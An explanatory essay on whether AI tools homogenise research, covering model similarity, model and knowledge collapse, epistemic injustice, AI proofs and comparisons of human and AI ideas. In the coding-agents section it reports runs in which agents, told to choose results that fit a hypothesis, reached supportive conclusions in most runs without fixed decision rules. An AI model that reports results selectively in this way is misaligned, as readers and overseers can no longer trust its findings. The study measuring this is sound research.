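Asking another company's model for a second opinion often produces a similar answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and compared embeddings of the answers. For the pairs of different models they report in detail, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, built by companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary iPhone case.

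These scores are hard to interpret without human answers for comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that even different ideas score about 0.7 when they answer the same request. Counts of ideas are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may partly be reproducing a human habit.

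Researchers have measured how alike AI models are, but they must mostly infer the causes because companies keep their training details private. Jiang and colleagues suggest two causes: shared data and training on text from other models. Olmo 3 is a documented case of the second, since its tuning examples came partly from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4 and other companies' models. A laboratory that used Olmo 3 to check GPT-4's suggestions would therefore be using a model trained partly on GPT-4's output.

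Models could also come to give similar answers without copying one another. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found that a leaning in one family's base model predicted which answers an unrelated family would concentrate on after tuning. This suggests that the task and the training data matter more than the particular model.

### Work that suits the tool

AI tools also speed up some kinds of research more than others. Suppose that a sociologist can study housing by analysing a million online adverts or by spending time with tenants, and that either project takes 12 months. An AI tool cuts the first to four months but the second only to 11, because it can type up interviews but can't win a tenant's trust. In three years, the sociologist could once finish three projects of either kind, but can now finish either nine studies of adverts or three of tenants. A university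 that counts publications will therefore reward the sociologist for studying adverts.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, compares this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to look there. Today's tools work better for some kinds of research than others. Zhang and colleagues judge that LLMs are comparatively mature at finding and combining literature but unreliable in open-ended work. Developers also find it easier to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems.

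The claim that quicker projects will crowd out slower ones is an inference. The sociologist could instead spend the eight months saved on the adverts visiting the tenants.

### When AI text becomes the next source

A feedback loop begins when AI-written text goes online and later models learn from it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found that indiscriminate training on models' output makes the tails of the original data, its rarest content, disappear, which they call model collapse. They measured this effect, but it depends on how developers use the text. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites research showing that developers can avoid collapse by adding new data to the old data instead of replacing it.

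The loop can also work without retraining, because many chatbots look up web pages before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT to list the best films ever made and then writes an article about them unaided. If a chatbot later retrieves that article, it will repeat ChatGPT's list, and software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article. A review article whose authors let a model choose the themes could have the same effect on a scientific field, though this is an inference from the film example.

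Peterson tested whether people who can see the value of rare knowledge would stop the loop. In his simulation, everything there is to know about a subject forms a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people choose whether to buy a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper sample from an AI, or do nothing. The AI's samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge, and people earn more if their own sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth. They learn from earlier rounds which source pays better. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes public knowledge is all there is to know.

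Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge *p* and the true curve *q* with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = √[½ ∫ (√*p*(*x*) − √*q*(*x*))² d*x*]

After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson calls this progressive narrowing "knowledge collapse".

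These results depend heavily on the assumptions. A cut at 0.75 standard deviations puts more than 40% of the true curve out of the AI's reach. When Peterson moved the cut to two standard deviations, which excludes only about 5%, the effect was minimal. The damage was also smaller when people learned the value of rare knowledge faster. Without new generations, the tails became thinner but the problem did not keep getting worse, so true collapse requires new generations who assume that the knowledge they inherit is all there is. Peterson describes the curve as a metaphor, and the simulation is better read as a list of conditions to watch for than as a forecast.

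A later model, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describes another route. People who work out a problem for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, so shared knowledge may stop growing if they take an AI's advice instead. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the result depends on how much less effort people would make, which the model does not measure. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend.

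### Newer models compared with a web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* found that newer models gave broader answers than older ones in three of the four model families it covers. This suggests that the feedback loop is not yet the strongest influence on models, since it should make newer models' answers narrower. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 different requests for each topic. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims that meant the same thing, and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic with the formula used in the sleep table.

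Newer models in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families produced more diverse claims than older ones, but newer Qwen models did not. Every model was less diverse than the web pages found by a simple Google search. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 web pages. The web pages were at least 18.7% more diverse, and the difference is probably larger because the researchers had not exhausted the claims they contained. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

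The newest models in this comparison date from 2025, so later models may have narrowed the gap. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so fabricated claims could raise a model's score.

Giving the models web pages to consult made their answers more diverse, with some of the largest gains on topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The researchers had searched from the United States, and gains were larger on topics for which the search had found more varied pages. They warn that these gains could disappear if AI-written text comes to dominate the pages that models retrieve.

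## Why might this weaken a community's grasp of complex subjects?

If a community stops using a method, the facts that only this method could uncover never reach the web. Researchers can't look them up there, as they can with facts that a chatbot leaves out. The loss is greatest for complex subjects, whose causes differ from place to place and operate at several levels, from a person's body to an employer's rules.

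### Why do patients stop taking a medicine?

Suppose that doctors prescribe a tablet for high blood pressure to 10,000 people, and 3,000 of them stop collecting it within a year. Three teams try to find out why. (All the findings in this example are invented.)

The first team trains an AI model on pharmacy records. Of the 1,000 patients the model rates most likely to stop taking their medication, 700 do, compared with 300 in an average thousand. This helps a clinic with only one nurse to make phone calls decide which patients to call. But the strongest warning sign is a late second prescription, which is an early symptom of stopping rather than a cause, so the nurse still doesn't know what to say to them.

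The second team runs a trial with 4,000 new patients and sends text-message reminders to a random half of them. Of the patients who get reminders, 27% stop, compared with 30% of those who don't. Because chance decided who got the messages, the team can be fairly confident that the messages caused the difference. But the trial tests only the remedy that somebody thought of, and most of the patients who stopped without reminders would have stopped even with them.

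The third team interviews 40 patients. Several are lorry drivers who gave up the tablet because it makes them urinate often and they can't keep pulling over. Others collect every box so as not to upset their doctor, then put it in a drawer. Forty interviews can't show how common either behaviour is, but they do reveal a problem with the first team's records, which count the people who store the tablets in a drawer as taking them. If 1,400 of the 7,000 people who keep collecting the tablet never take it, then 4,400 people in total aren't taking it. A model that predicted collection perfectly would miss 1,400 of them, or nearly a third.

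The interviews also give researchers an idea for a new trial, in which drivers take the tablet after work. Researchers could not have got this idea from the pharmacy records, which don't include toilet breaks. If prediction became easy and interviewing did not, the field could report better accuracy every year without ever learning about the tablets left in drawers.

### The argument, step by step

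Messeri and Crockett argue that AI could lead scientists as a group to produce more but understand less. Their argument has several steps, most of which evidence could disprove.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI tools promise more output and less bias, so scientists adopt and trust them | Empirical | Scientists check the tools as strictly as any other instrument |
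| Researchers move towards questions and methods that suit the tools | Empirical | They spend the time saved on slower methods |
| Other methods and standpoints lose ground | Empirical | These keep their funding, staff and readers |
| The community does not notice | Empirical | Researchers can say what their tools leave out |
| The remaining methods cannot supply what the lost ones did | Empirical, and different for each subject | Prediction answers the questions that people had |
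| Understanding matters as well as output | Value judgement | No observation could, so people have to argue about aims |

It is easy to believe that AI will make researchers more productive. Trotta (2026), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, recalls a colleague who could now do in a day what used to take three months, by telling an LLM what code to write. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, when it was hard and when their workload was heavy. Research often meets all three conditions. They also cite evidence that people trust AI more outside their own expertise, where they are least able to check it.

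Messeri and Crockett describe a precedent for the move towards convenient methods. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires about people's own behaviour became more common than direct measurements of it, because questionnaires are easy to put online. The need for funding may strengthen this tendency. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, notes that social scientists are turning to the technology industry as public funding becomes scarce, which gives them a reason to choose questions that suit automated tools and the companies that sell them.

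Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient until a disease arrives. They distinguish a monoculture of knowing, in which the questions and methods best suited to AI dominate, from a monoculture of knowers, in which the standpoints that AI can express dominate. A standpoint is a perspective that comes from someone's social position or experience and may help them notice things others miss, as driving a lorry did in the tablet study.

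A research method can lose ground in its share of studies or in the number of them. Suppose a field used to publish 100 studies a year, 20 of them based on interviews, and with AI it publishes 300, 25 of them based on interviews. The share has fallen from 20% to about 8%, but there are more interview studies than before. Whether the community has lost anything depends on how people choose what they read. Someone who reads 100 papers picked at random will now come across about eight interview studies instead of 20, while someone who searches for interview studies will find more.

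### Three illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett think scientists would have trouble noticing a monoculture because of illusions of understanding, which are mistaken beliefs about how much they understand. They describe three, and the tablet study could produce all of them.

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand something in more detail than they do. The first team has this illusion if its model picks out the right patients and the team concludes that it knows why they stop. In experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it more highly, without any basis. Others overestimated their own knowledge after searching the internet for explanations. The participants in such experiments were mostly members of the public or students, and Messeri and Crockett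 list as an open question whether expertise protects scientists from this illusion in their own field.

The illusion of exploratory breadth goes with a monoculture of knowing. Other teams get the pharmacy records and test 500 hypotheses about age, dose and distance from the pharmacy. The field seems to have explored the subject widely, but it has tested only hypotheses about things that pharmacies record.

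The illusion of objectivity goes with a monoculture of knowers. Suppose a team asks an LLM to play 1,000 patients and explain why each stopped taking a medication. Nearly all the answers mention forgetfulness or side effects, the reasons that health websites usually give. The answers reflect the people who wrote the training text and the developers who tuned the model, but the team mistakenly believes either that software has no standpoint or that 1,000 simulated patients cover every standpoint.

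Messeri and Crockett do not expect better models to remove these illusions, and they suspect that more convincing models could worsen them by attracting more trust. This is plausible for the illusion of explanatory depth, because people using a model that is nearly always right have less reason to wonder what they have missed. It is less clear for the illusion of objectivity, because a better model might represent the lorry drivers too.

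The argument may hold even without the illusions. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that institutions can accept a finished text as an achievement in interpretation even if nobody involved is under an illusion. A head of department may know that pharmacy records leave out the drawers and still hire the candidate with nine papers over the one with three. Some scientists do seem to see the problem, since respondents to Codreanu and colleagues' survey themselves reported the tilt towards safer questions. If rewards drive the narrowing, pointing it out will not be enough to stop it.

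### Whose knowledge counts?

The lorry drivers knew about the toilet breaks, but nobody had asked them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that people can be wronged specifically as knowers, and describes two forms of this injustice. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves, as when a doctor assumes that a driver who complains about a tablet is making excuses. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or explain an experience because their group has had little say in shaping shared concepts. Fricker's best-known example is women whose colleagues harassed them at work before there was a term for sexual harassment.

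Messeri and Crockett argue that when nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared standpoint for a neutral view, and that this became visible only after people from other backgrounds joined them. Messeri and Crockett support this with findings that scientists' topics correlate with their race and gender, and that teams with more ethnic or gender diversity produce work that is cited more often. These findings are correlations, and citations measure how much attention work receives rather than how well scientists understand a subject. Messeri and Crockett also report that work by scholars from minority groups tends to be more innovative but that other scientists take it up less, so admitting more people to a field doesn't guarantee that others will consider their ideas.

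Tali Otmani (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur*, extends this concern to disability. Developers tend to design for an imagined "universal user" who is young, Western, not disabled and fluent in a dominant language. Otmani argues that disabled people are doubly marginalised, because developers leave them out of the design and the resulting systems then stereotype them. Someone who studies an under-represented group, uses qualitative methods and writes in a less common language would also be at a disadvantage when AI helps to evaluate papers. That last claim is partly an inference from tests of LLMs as judges of general question-answering, which is a quite different task from reviewing a paper on disability.

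Wealth could have a similar effect. *On the ethical and moral dimensions of using artificial intelligence*, an article about AI tools that combine the results of many medical studies, warns that countries and universities with more computing power could dominate the literature by publishing more.

Ignoring the drivers because of prejudice wrongs them even if science loses nothing by it. Science is worse off only if what they know is true, useful and hard to learn in another way. AI could help with both problems if researchers used it to reach more people. A team that can't afford interpreters might use a model to translate its interviews, and so hear from patients it would otherwise have excluded. If the team used the same model to simulate those patients instead, it would still be excluding them.

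### When a correct answer is enough

For some aims, a reliable prediction or a treatment that works is enough. The clinic with one nurse could choose whom to ring without knowing why patients stop. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works.

Philosophers have debated this using the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes without revealing the principles behind its success. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) describes a widely held view that scientists who depend on work they cannot check themselves need to trust someone who can answer for it, and argues that with an opaque AI there may be no such person. Ortmann, in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample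 and argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system once they have established that it is reliable. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) goes further and counts AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge. Messeri and Crockett could accept all of this, because their concern is understanding, and a biologist can know a protein's shape without knowing why it folds that way.

The effort to understand a subject is harder to justify when AI's predictions are good. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) try to justify it in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, even assuming that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They argue that a community that understands its subject can still anticipate failures, find their causes and correct them. For example, if the pharmacies start posting the tablets automatically every month, late second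 prescriptions will disappear and the model will lose its best warning sign. Someone who knows about the drivers and the drawers could still work out whom to ring.

Heidari and Mohseni also reply to the objection that no scientist understands everything anyway. A physicist who relies on a statistician can question the statistician, so the understanding still exists somewhere in the community. If an AI takes over the statistician's work, there may be nobody left to ask. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use an unexplained treatment while researchers work on the explanation, and they admit this research takes money from the search for new treatments.

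This is a good argument for keeping people who understand the subject, but a weaker one for variety, because a community could understand it thoroughly and still understand it in only one way. Heidari and Mohseni treat the evidence of narrowing as evidence about current tools, and suggest that more capable systems might compensate by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

### Proofs without understanding

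AI could weaken mathematicians' understanding of their subject even if its proofs are correct, which a computer can check. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) is a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They write that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now announce solutions so quickly that nobody has time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions that new ideas need.

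In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. On this view, a proof that a machine has written and checked is one more tool, and people can choose which proofs are worth the effort of understanding.

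Heidari and Mohseni see an important difference between earlier computer-assisted proofs and some new AI-written ones. When Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, their computer checked more cases than any person could, but people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. An AI-written proof may have no strategy that any human has grasped. People may still work one out afterwards, so the damage to the community's understanding depends on whether anyone does that work and gets credit for it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling explanations, much as mathematicians have for new proofs.

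Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, worries instead that the letter implies there is only one right attitude to understanding and problem-solving. Some mathematicians seek understanding to solve problems, others solve problems to gain understanding, and many are somewhere in between. Gowers thinks this range has been good for mathematics. If journals and departments adopted the view he sees implied in the letter, mathematicians would judge one another by narrower standards, even though the letter was written to protest against another kind of narrowing.

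### Was research more varied before?

In the other reply on Proofs and Prompts, Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Journals competed for results and departments counted papers long before chatbots existed. *Breaking the gatekeepers* describes biomedicine as a field that centralised review already controls, and contrasts it with AI research, where a student can post a new design online and see companies use it within weeks.

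Messeri and Crockett concede much of this. They say new tools always tend to create monocultures when scientists rush to use them, and that the tension between prediction and explanation is older than today's AI. They consider AI more dangerous because it has so many uses and because scientists may treat it as a superhuman colleague. Since this is a claim about degree, testing it would mean comparing AI with how earlier tools spread, not with an ideal community that never existed.

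AI may also make researchers more versatile. Crockett writes that recent advances in LLMs let their own laboratory pursue questions that were out of reach a few years ago. One contributor to *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice* argues that research has become harder as literatures and datasets have grown, and that AI could make every step easier. A small team of interviewers could then add a simulation to its work. Heidari and Mohseni welcome the use of AI to learn unfamiliar methods, but warn that a researcher who cannot program cannot properly check a simulation.

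Even if every team learns its new method well, the field can narrow. Imagine ten laboratories that each use a different method, one of which is sorting texts with an LLM. The other nine then start spending half their time on text-sorting. Each of the nine is more versatile, but text-sorting has grown from 10% of the field's work to 55%, and every other method has shrunk from 10% to 5%. If each laboratory had instead spent half its time on the method of the laboratory next door, all ten would be more versatile and every method would still make up 10% of the work. The effect on the field therefore depends on whether AI makes many methods easier to learn or mainly one.

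## Are AI-generated ideas and analyses less varied than human ones?

Researchers can test this by giving people and AI models the same task and comparing how much the results vary. People have usually produced more varied ideas than AI models have. The evidence on data analysis is less clear, and in one recent comparison an AI agent tried more methods than human teams did.

### Early experiments

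Doshi and Hauser gave writers AI-generated story ideas. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), evaluators found the individual stories more creative, but different writers' stories became more alike. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 with people's ideas in five datasets, which included business ideas and new uses for an object. The AI ideas were more alike in every dataset, though the difference ranged from small to enormous.

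In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one research idea each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. A program removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the AI, rated the top-ranked AI ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas.

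In a test by Si and colleagues, only about 200 of every 4,000 AI ideas were distinct, even though the prompt listed earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. This doesn't prove that people would do better, because the test didn't ask anyone to write 4,000 ideas. The test also gets harder as the list grows, because an idea counted as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8.

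The novelty comparison gave the AI another advantage. Reviewers saw the AI's top few ideas out of thousands, while 37 of the 49 researchers had thought up theirs on the spot.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea, and new reviewers scored the results out of 10.

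| Average score | AI ideas: as proposed | AI ideas: carried out | Human ideas: as proposed | Human ideas: carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead to the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, the human ideas' advantage could be due to chance. A proposal's high novelty score therefore seems to be weak evidence of how novel the finished research will look.

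### More original one by one, less varied together

Suppose ten researchers are planning studies of teenagers' sleep. Without AI, they have ten different ideas. Reviewers would score two of the ideas 8 out of 10 for novelty and the rest 4, an average of 4.8. With AI, all ten researchers propose to test whether dimmer street lighting helps, and a reviewer who sees only one of these proposals gives it an 8. The average novelty score rises to 8, but the number of different ideas falls from ten to one.

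Each reviewer is right that the idea is new, because nobody has published it yet. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software that scores an idea's novelty by comparing it with the published literature. A thousand ideas could all pass such a test and still be variations on a handful of templates, so somebody has to compare the ideas with one another to detect the narrowing.

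This also explains how Si and colleagues could get high novelty ratings for ideas from a repetitive model. Two hundred distinct ideas are plenty to choose from when reviewers will see only the best few. Thousands of researchers who each want their own idea would need far more.

### What scientists thought of AI ideas about their own papers

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. The researchers started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used an AI model to extract the puzzle each paper addressed and its background, and discarded any extract that revealed the paper's hypotheses.

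They then had 26 models propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two were agents that search the web. Each participating author received five of these hypotheses about their own paper and scored each one for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

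For any given paper, the chat models' hypotheses resembled one another more than the hypotheses in any other group did. The reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses, which differed from one model to another and from those of the chat models and the scientists. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company were especially alike, so switching between companies' chat models may not add much variety.

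They could not establish whether reasoning models' ideas were less varied than people's. Their survey is not well suited to that question because each puzzle came with only one human team's hypotheses. It can't show how much the hypotheses of a hundred teams would have varied on the same puzzle.

The clearest difference between people and models concerned null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, relationship or difference. For example, a null hypothesis might be that using a phone before bed has no effect on teenagers' memory. Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often, including the agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn to neglect null hypotheses because scientists publish so few null findings. (They also looked for a shortage of null findings in 39 million published papers.)

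If forty teams take their ideas from such models, they may all look for ways phones harm memory, with none trying to show that phones make no difference. But this result concerns what models suggest unprompted, and scientists can ask for a null hypothesis.

Scientists' preferences also matter, because an idea affects a field only if someone adopts it. The scientists in the survey preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, even after Bao and colleagues adjusted for the scientists' ratings of each idea. A 0.2 increase in cosine similarity was associated with about 0.26 points more willingness to adopt an idea on a nine-point scale (1.28 × 0.2). Scientists also cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. An extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness, compared with 0.12 for novelty.

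These preferences could have opposite effects on how varied research is. If a hundred scientists get the same five suggestions and each picks the one closest to their earlier work, their choices will differ, though each scientist will explore less. A shared preference for likely ideas would instead push them all towards safe projects, which is consistent with the tilt towards safer questions in Codreanu and colleagues' survey.

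Bao and colleagues sent each scientist the five hypotheses that differed most from one another, so the ratings may make the models look more varied than they are in daily use. Someone who asks one chatbot for five ideas will probably get a narrower set.

Social scientists gave the AI ideas the lowest scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst in fields with competing interpretations because there is no consensus to imitate. If so, models are least useful in the fields where methodological pluralism matters most.

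### When people and models answer the same question

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students from various disciplines and 25 models, so they could measure how much the people's and the models' answers varied. Participants saw a list of 13 features of academic papers, such as discipline and the estimated share of women among the authors, and chose the five they thought would best predict whether a paper discusses racial or gender inequality. They then chose three pairs of features they thought would matter in combination, and wrote theories to explain their choices. Li and colleagues compared the predictions with patterns that a machine-learning program had found in tens of thousands of papers.

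Raters who did not know the source of the theories preferred those written by the models. But on every task, at least 92% of the models' theories fell into a single dense cluster, compared with at most 32% of the people's. The average distance between two theories was 2.2 times as large for people as for models. The models wrote more than twice as much, which might affect this measure, but the people's predictions and errors also varied more, by 86% on average.

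The extra variety helped when Li and colleagues averaged each group's predictions. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the average score from random guessing.

| Task | Average person | People pooled | Average model | Models pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

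On the first task, people and models did about equally well individually, but pooling added 0.17 to the people's score and only 0.06 to the models'. The models' errors were more correlated, so averaging removed less of the error. The people's gain remained when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size, so it did not depend on there being more people than models.

Variety did not always make up for weaker individual predictions. On the third task, the models' individual predictions were so much better that the models stayed ahead after pooling. The first task was the only one where the pooled scores differed by clearly more than chance. On a fourth task, which involved pairs of features for gender, both groups did little better than guessing.

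People's ideas are probably more varied partly because people know different things. A former nurse and a former lawyer who study inequality will start from different cases. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes research suggesting that separate answers from one model lack this division of knowledge. Li and colleagues suspect that different models lack it too, because the models all learn from large, overlapping bodies of text. A twenty-fifth model would then add less new information than a twenty-fifth scientist. If this explanation is right, a more capable model could give better answers without giving more varied ones.

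People's theories became more alike after Li and colleagues showed them the machine-learning results. The average distance between people's theories fell by about 12%, while the models' theories stayed about as close together as before. People should converge somewhat when they see new evidence, and that convergence is easier to value when they started with different theories.

### Do AI agents all analyse data the same way?

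Coding agents, which are AI systems that can write and run programs on their own, can carry out a whole statistical study. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two of them test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, such as government help with jobs and housing. Earlier, 73 human teams had studied the same question with the same survey data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

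Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (using GPT-5.5) 20 times under each of three prompts, for a total of 120 runs. In each run, the agent planned the study, analysed the data and wrote a conclusion without human help. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code's 20 runs produced 1,058 statistical analyses and Codex's produced 359. A random sample of 20 human teams had produced 342.

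More analyses do not always mean more variety, so the researchers also broke each analysis down into 174 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a particular country. If one analysis makes choices A, B and C and another makes B, C and D, they share two of four choices, a similarity of 0.5. The median similarity between two analyses was about 0.45 for both the human teams and Claude Code, and 0.70 for Codex. Codex matched the human teams in the number of analyses, but its analyses were much more alike. Alizadeh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that it matched the teams' methodological diversity.

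Claude Code's result is better evidence against homogenisation, because its repeated runs varied about as much as the work of 20 separate teams. But its analyses sometimes varied in different ways from the teams' analyses. Claude Code often put both the number of immigrants living in a country and the number arriving into one main analysis, which none of the sampled human teams did. It included Eastern Europe in only 10% of its runs, and Codex in 5%, compared with 25% of the human teams. If these agents replaced the teams, the field would gain some statistical methods but lose evidence about Eastern Europe.

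The other two prompts tested how easily someone could steer the agents. In one, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. In the other, they told it to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted this hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
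| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select results that fit | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made little difference. The instruction to select results changed nearly all of Claude Code's conclusions but hardly changed its estimates. The share of estimates that showed a clear negative effect rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance.

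Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under this last prompt, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans did not specify what would count as support, and at least ten of those 12 runs found support. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Eighteen of the 20 runs found support, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. A rule gives little protection if the agent writes it after someone has asked for a particular result.

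Claude Code's methods therefore remained varied while its judgements became nearly uniform. Many researchers who all ask for the same result could get different analyses that reach the same conclusion. It is hard to judge how common this would be from one research question and two agents, especially as Codex barely responded to the instruction. The human teams received no similar instruction, and they might have followed one too.

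### How a narrow pool can produce a great discovery

AI systems have solved several famous open problems despite this repetition. In July 2026, Claude Fable helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible close to any point. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole.

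The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't reveal which point it came from. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that checking this is extremely quick, but that finding such a map by brute force looks highly unlikely. For the determinant to be constant, 1,299 coefficients must be zero, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The two-dimensional case remains open.

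This is strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what people have already written. Bao and colleagues argue that systems drawing only on published literature are "condemned to recombination". If Fable was only recombining existing work, then recombination can produce much more than repetition.

But one discovery shows how good a system's best idea is and gives little evidence of how varied its ideas are. Suppose there are 30 open problems and ten ways to attack them, and each approach solves three problems that the others can't. An AI that is brilliant at three approaches and never tries the other seven will solve nine problems, perhaps including some that people had failed to solve for decades. Running it another thousand times will not solve any more. The nine solutions will make headlines, but the other 21 problems will stay open, and few people will suspect that a lack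 of variety is the reason.

Repetitive search also does less harm in mathematics than in most fields, because a researcher can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that passes the check. A theory of why patients stop taking their tablets cannot be checked as quickly, so researchers may need rival theories to find out what is wrong with the one they favour.

People also helped choose the question. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. A community can get varied results from one model if its members bring it varied problems.

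Results are less favourable on everyday research tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models for Epoch AI, using tasks from the group's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to choose between its own idea and a colleague's could further narrow the range of ideas.

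### Which results may be out of date?

GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now several generations old, so the exact figures from experiments with them, such as 200 distinct ideas in 4,000, probably do not describe current models. Bao and colleagues' survey is newer but includes no models from 2026. Its finding that chat models cluster may matter less now that the leading models reason before answering. The shortage of null hypotheses may well persist, since the reasoning models in the survey had it too, but confirming this would require a new test.

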